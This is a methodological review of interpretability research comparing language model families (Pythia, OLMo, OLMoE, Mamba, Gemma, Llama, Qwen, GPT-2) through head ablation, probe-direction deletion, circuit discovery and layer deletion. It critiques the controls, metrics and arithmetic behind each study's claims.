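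For the city task, Xu used prompts of the form "Anna lives in Paris. Paul lives in London. Anna lives in". Before ablation, the models' accuracy was 49.0% for Pythia, 79.0% for OLMo and 91.0% for OLMoE. Ablating the five Pythia heads that attend most strongly to the correct city raised Pythia's accuracy to 86.4%. Four of the five attend mainly to the first token, and Xu suggests that their output was interfering with the task.

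Xu advises ablating heads individually to find such cases. Each of the five heads raised accuracy by 13 to 23 points when ablated alone, which would add up to at least 65 points, but Pythia had only 51 points to gain. The group effect therefore can't be roughly the sum of the individual effects here, as Xu says it is. A continuous metric would show whether the effects add up.

Excluding heads that attend mainly to the first token had opposite effects in Pythia and OLMo. In Pythia, the next five heads on the list seemed to support the task, since ablating them lowered accuracy by 16.2 points. In OLMo, ablating the heads selected by the same rule lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points, because the rule had excluded the heads the task depended on. A selection rule tuned on one model family could therefore make another appear to have no specialised heads.

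The city task is a counterexample to Xu's conclusion that no two of the 12 combinations of task and model share the same leading group of heads with a comparable effect. Previous-token heads were the leading group in both OLMo and OLMoE on this task. Ablating them lowered accuracy by 32.0 points from 79.0 in OLMo and by 37.6 points from 91.0 in OLMoE, a loss of about 41% of the intact accuracy in each model.

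This similarity also bears on Xu's proposed explanation, which is that mixture-of-experts models build such tasks on top of previous-token heads. The evidence comes from three tasks in OLMoE:

| Task | Accuracy lost without 8 previous-token heads | Accuracy lost without the 5 heads chosen for the task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Later year | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Next item in a sequence | 57.6 | 1.7 |
| Person's city | 37.6 | 9.2 |

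The first row depends on the metric. By logit difference, ablating the five task heads did slightly more damage than ablating the eight previous-token heads (2.33 against 2.21). The third row doesn't distinguish OLMoE from OLMo, which has no experts. That leaves the sequence task, where the contrast is large but the test set has only 118 sequences. Xu presents the idea as a hypothesis and suggests testing it on Mixtral and DBRX, two other mixture-of-experts models.

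### Whether GPT-2 small can complete the names

Xu reports that GPT-2 small can't do the name-completion task. Its top answer was the right name on 13% of prompts, and it ranked the right name above the wrong one on 57%, where guessing would give 50%. This is surprising because Wang and colleagues originally identified the circuit for this task in the same model. Gong and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 2.57 in the intact model, which makes the right name about 13 times as likely as the wrong one.

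The metric can't explain the conflict, because the 57% figure compares only the two names. Xu's prompts also have the usual form, in which two people go to a place and one gives something to the other.

The most likely explanation is that Xu tested a different model. The "GPT-2 124M" in Xu's companion paper is a nanoGPT model with the same layout as GPT-2 small, trained on the web-text dataset FineWeb. The name-completion study doesn't specify which 124-million-parameter model it used. If it used the same one, the result shows that training can make two models with the same layout differ greatly in skill, and it doesn't support Xu's conclusion that models of this size can't do the task.

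### How much could come from the random seed

Xu tested one checkpoint of each 1B model, so chance variation between training runs could account for some of the differences. Such variation was large across the six runs of the 51-million-parameter model that Xu trained to retrieve a code word.

In one run, ablating four heads in the first layer lowered accuracy from 84% to 15%, while ablating all 32 heads in the last two layers lowered it by only 2 points. In another run, ablating four heads in the last two layers lowered accuracy from 53% to 27%, and ablating the same four first-layer heads as in the first run lowered it to 25%. A layer profile would peak at the first layer in the first run and probably at both ends in the second, although the architecture and training data were the same.

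The second run also contradicts Xu's summary that ablating one run's heads has no effect on another run, because ablating the first-layer heads damaged both. However, Xu gives no control with random first-layer heads for the second run, so some of that damage might come from disturbing the first layer.

Changing the training data does not always change which heads pass the threshold for induction. In Xu's FineWeb model, the same five heads passed before and after further training on OpenWebText. FineWeb and OpenWebText are both English web text, and the further training was short, so this is weak evidence about models trained on different data from the start, like Pythia and OLMo.

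### Pythia and Mamba: where one direction matters

*Refit the Probe* compares Pythia with Mamba, a state-space model, by deleting the direction that a probe uses to read a variable the task requires. In one task, the model has to track how many brackets are open at each point in a sequence. The experiments replace both models' embeddings and output layers and fine-tune them on the same sequences, so differences between tokenizers don't affect the comparison.

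The table lists the layer where the probe was most accurate and the layer where deleting the probe's direction did the most damage, counting layers from 0. Damage is the share of above-chance accuracy lost, averaged over four fine-tuning runs.

| Model | Best probe | Most damage | Relative depth of most damage | Damage there, mean ± SD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia 160M | Layer 11 | Layer 7 | 0.64 | 30% ± 19 |
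| Pythia 410M | Layer 22 | Layer 9 | 0.39 | 21% ± 23 |
| Mamba 130M | Layer 23 | Layer 19 | 0.83 | 46% ± 20 |

In all three models, damage peaks earlier than probe accuracy. The depths of the damage peaks give little evidence of a difference between families, since they differ more between the two Pythia models (0.25) than between Pythia 160M and Mamba (0.19). The heights of the peaks don't establish a difference either, because the 16-point gap between Mamba and Pythia 160M is only about 1.2 standard errors with four runs of each.

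An earlier analysis found a larger contrast because its intervention was faulty. Deleting the direction seemed not to matter at any layer of Mamba. A Mamba block returns its output separately from the residual stream, which doesn't yet include that output, and the analysis had fitted the probe to one set of activations and ablated another. Once both used the stream after the block, Mamba showed the largest peak of the three models.

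**Uninformative null results.** In the other main task, parity, the model tracks whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. Deleting the probe's direction at Mamba's last layer lowered accuracy by 0.02%. Activations varied no more along that direction than along a random one, so the ablation changed very little, and the result doesn't show whether Mamba uses the variable there.

An ablation may change the activation noticeably but leave the information in place. Suppose a model stores a binary variable $y$ twice, as $(y, y)$, and the probe reads only the first number. Setting that number to zero gives $(0, y)$, and both a new probe and the rest of the model can still recover $y$ from the second number. *Refit the Probe* therefore trains a new probe after each ablation. In a small Mamba model trained on parity, the new probe's accuracy was 0.988, compared with 0.987 before the ablation.

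Repeating the procedure removes more of the information. The researcher fits a probe, deletes its direction, fits another probe to what remains, and continues until the probes reach chance or the number of deletions reaches a limit. At a limit of 256 of the 768 dimensions, the results on parity changed completely:

| Model | Damage from one direction | Damage from repeated deletion | Damage from as many random directions |
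| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia 160M | 3.6% | 71% | 2.4% |
| Mamba 130M | 0.02% | 89% | 1.3% |

New probes could still recover some of the variable after these deletions, especially in Mamba, so a complete removal might do even more damage. On the bracket task, the control matters more because it reverses the order of the two models. Repeated deletion did 92% damage in Pythia and 71% in Mamba, while deleting random directions did 42% in Pythia and only 10% in Mamba. Subtracting the control leaves an excess of 50 points in Pythia and 61 in Mamba. The spread between runs is too large to conclude that Mamba depends more on the deleted directions.

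**Small models trained alike.** *Refit the Probe* also includes a design better suited to isolating architecture. It trains four-layer models from scratch on the same tasks, with about 830,000 parameters each and four seeds per architecture. Deleting 32 directions at the first layer where a probe could read the variable gave these losses:

| Architecture | Parity | Open brackets |
| --- | --- | --- |
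| Transformer | 52% ± 42 | 83% ± 11 |
| Mamba | 37% ± 46 | 56% ± 20 |
| Mamba-2 | 98% ± 5 | 67% ± 8 |

Ablating random directions reduces performance by at most 4%. On parity, the two state-space architectures differ more from each other than Mamba does from the transformer, and results for both Mamba and the transformer vary greatly between seeds. The ranking of architectures also changes with the task. These results don't support a general contrast between attention and state-space models, even though the experiment controls training much more closely than a comparison of released models can.

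*Refit the Probe* found a difference between 1.4-billion-parameter versions of Pythia and Mamba that disappeared when the models were compared at equal skill. The experiment trained both models to track open brackets, then used probes to recover the type of the most recently opened one. In the first attempt, the probe scored near chance (0.50) in Pythia but 0.81 in Mamba, and the two runs had also reached different accuracies on the task itself. The paper then probed each model when it first reached a fixed task accuracy, and again at the end of training. The probe scored 0.84 and 0.86 in Pythia, and 0.85 and 0.87 in Mamba. This experiment didn't use ablation, but a difference in skill could confound an ablation study in the same way.

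### Circuits in Gemma, Llama and Qwen

A similarity across families can also come from the method. Li and Subramani looked for circuits in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models on six tasks, including addition, name completion and science questions. They scored every component on each of 1,000 examples per task and kept the top 10% for each example. A task's circuit consisted of the components kept for at least half of the examples.

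Circuits made of whole heads and MLPs were consistent across examples. The task's circuit made up a median of 89% of each example's set with one scoring method and 78% with another. But ablating other tasks' circuits showed that these circuits were barely specific to their task. Circuits made of single MLP neurons were much more specific but less consistent, covering only about 4% of a typical example's set.

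Some of the overlap that makes Gemma's circuits unspecific is unavoidable at this level of detail because the model has so few MLPs. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLPs and 208 heads, so the top 10% is 23 components. In the Gemma circuits from one scoring method, 94% to 99% of the components were MLPs. Two circuits that each contain 23 of the 26 MLPs must share at least 20 of them, however different the tasks are.

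The same arithmetic can create a false difference between families. Llama 3.2 3B has 28 MLPs and 672 heads, so its top 10% is 70 components. Even if these include every MLP, MLPs make up only 40% of the set, close to the maximum of 41% that Li and Subramani report (a task's circuit can be slightly smaller than 70). The Gemma and Llama circuits may both contain nearly all of their model's MLPs, with more places left for heads in Llama's. Llama's lower MLP percentage is therefore not enough to show that it relies more on attention than Gemma does.

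Li and Subramani compared each circuit with random components of the same number and type. This control is sensible for circuits made mostly of heads, but a Gemma circuit with 23 MLPs leaves only three other MLPs to draw from, so the match can't be exact. The control also doesn't match depth or the size of the disturbance.

The scoring method affects the result more than the task does. Circuits that the two methods found for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average, where 1 means identical and 0 means no shared components. Circuits that one of those methods found for different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average. If one study used the first method on Gemma and another used the second on Qwen, the circuits could look very different just because the methods differ.

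Training can change consistency too. In OLMo 2 1B, the share of components that recurred across examples was highest during the first 32 billion tokens of pretraining and then declined. A difference in consistency between two released families could therefore reflect how long their developers trained them.

### Deleting whole layers

The oldest of these comparisons, by Lad and colleagues (2024), covers four sizes each of GPT-2 and Pythia, which is an advantage over the head studies. The severe damage from deleting the first layer is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one training run. But it is weak evidence that the models share stages of inference, since deleting the first layer also severely damages ResNets.

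Layer deletion is a form of zero ablation, so the curves of GPT-2 and Pythia might look alike only because of constant outputs and the size of the disturbance. Mean ablation and size-matched perturbations would help test this.

Lad and colleagues suggest that the middle layers share their work. A more direct test would delete groups of these layers and, as a control, apply equally large disturbances to the same groups.

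Song and colleagues found that the layers that seem to matter change depending on whether a model chooses an answer or writes one out. For more recent families such as Llama and Qwen, a claim that two models share critical layers for some ability should therefore hold in both cases.

### Claims and checks

| Study | Claim | Checks passed | Checks missing or incomplete |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Xu | Different types of head matter for the same task in Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE | Shared single-token vocabulary, two metrics, ten random sets for some groups | Ten random sets for previous-token heads, repeated 1B training runs, equal shares of heads removed, joint ablations in every model |
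| *Refit the Probe* | A variable is easiest to read at a different layer from the one where deleting its direction does most damage | Same activations for probe and ablation, random directions, new probes after ablation, four seeds | Complete removal of the variable in the pretrained models, and enough runs to compare the heights of peaks |
| Li and Subramani | Circuits of heads and MLPs are consistent across examples but not specific to a task | Five models from three families, held-out questions, zero and mean ablation | Random sets matched for depth and disturbance size, and allowance for the small number of MLPs |
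| Lad and colleagues | GPT-2 and Pythia share stages of inference | Several sizes per family, and other measurements besides deletion | Size-matched disturbances, and joint deletions with aligned controls |
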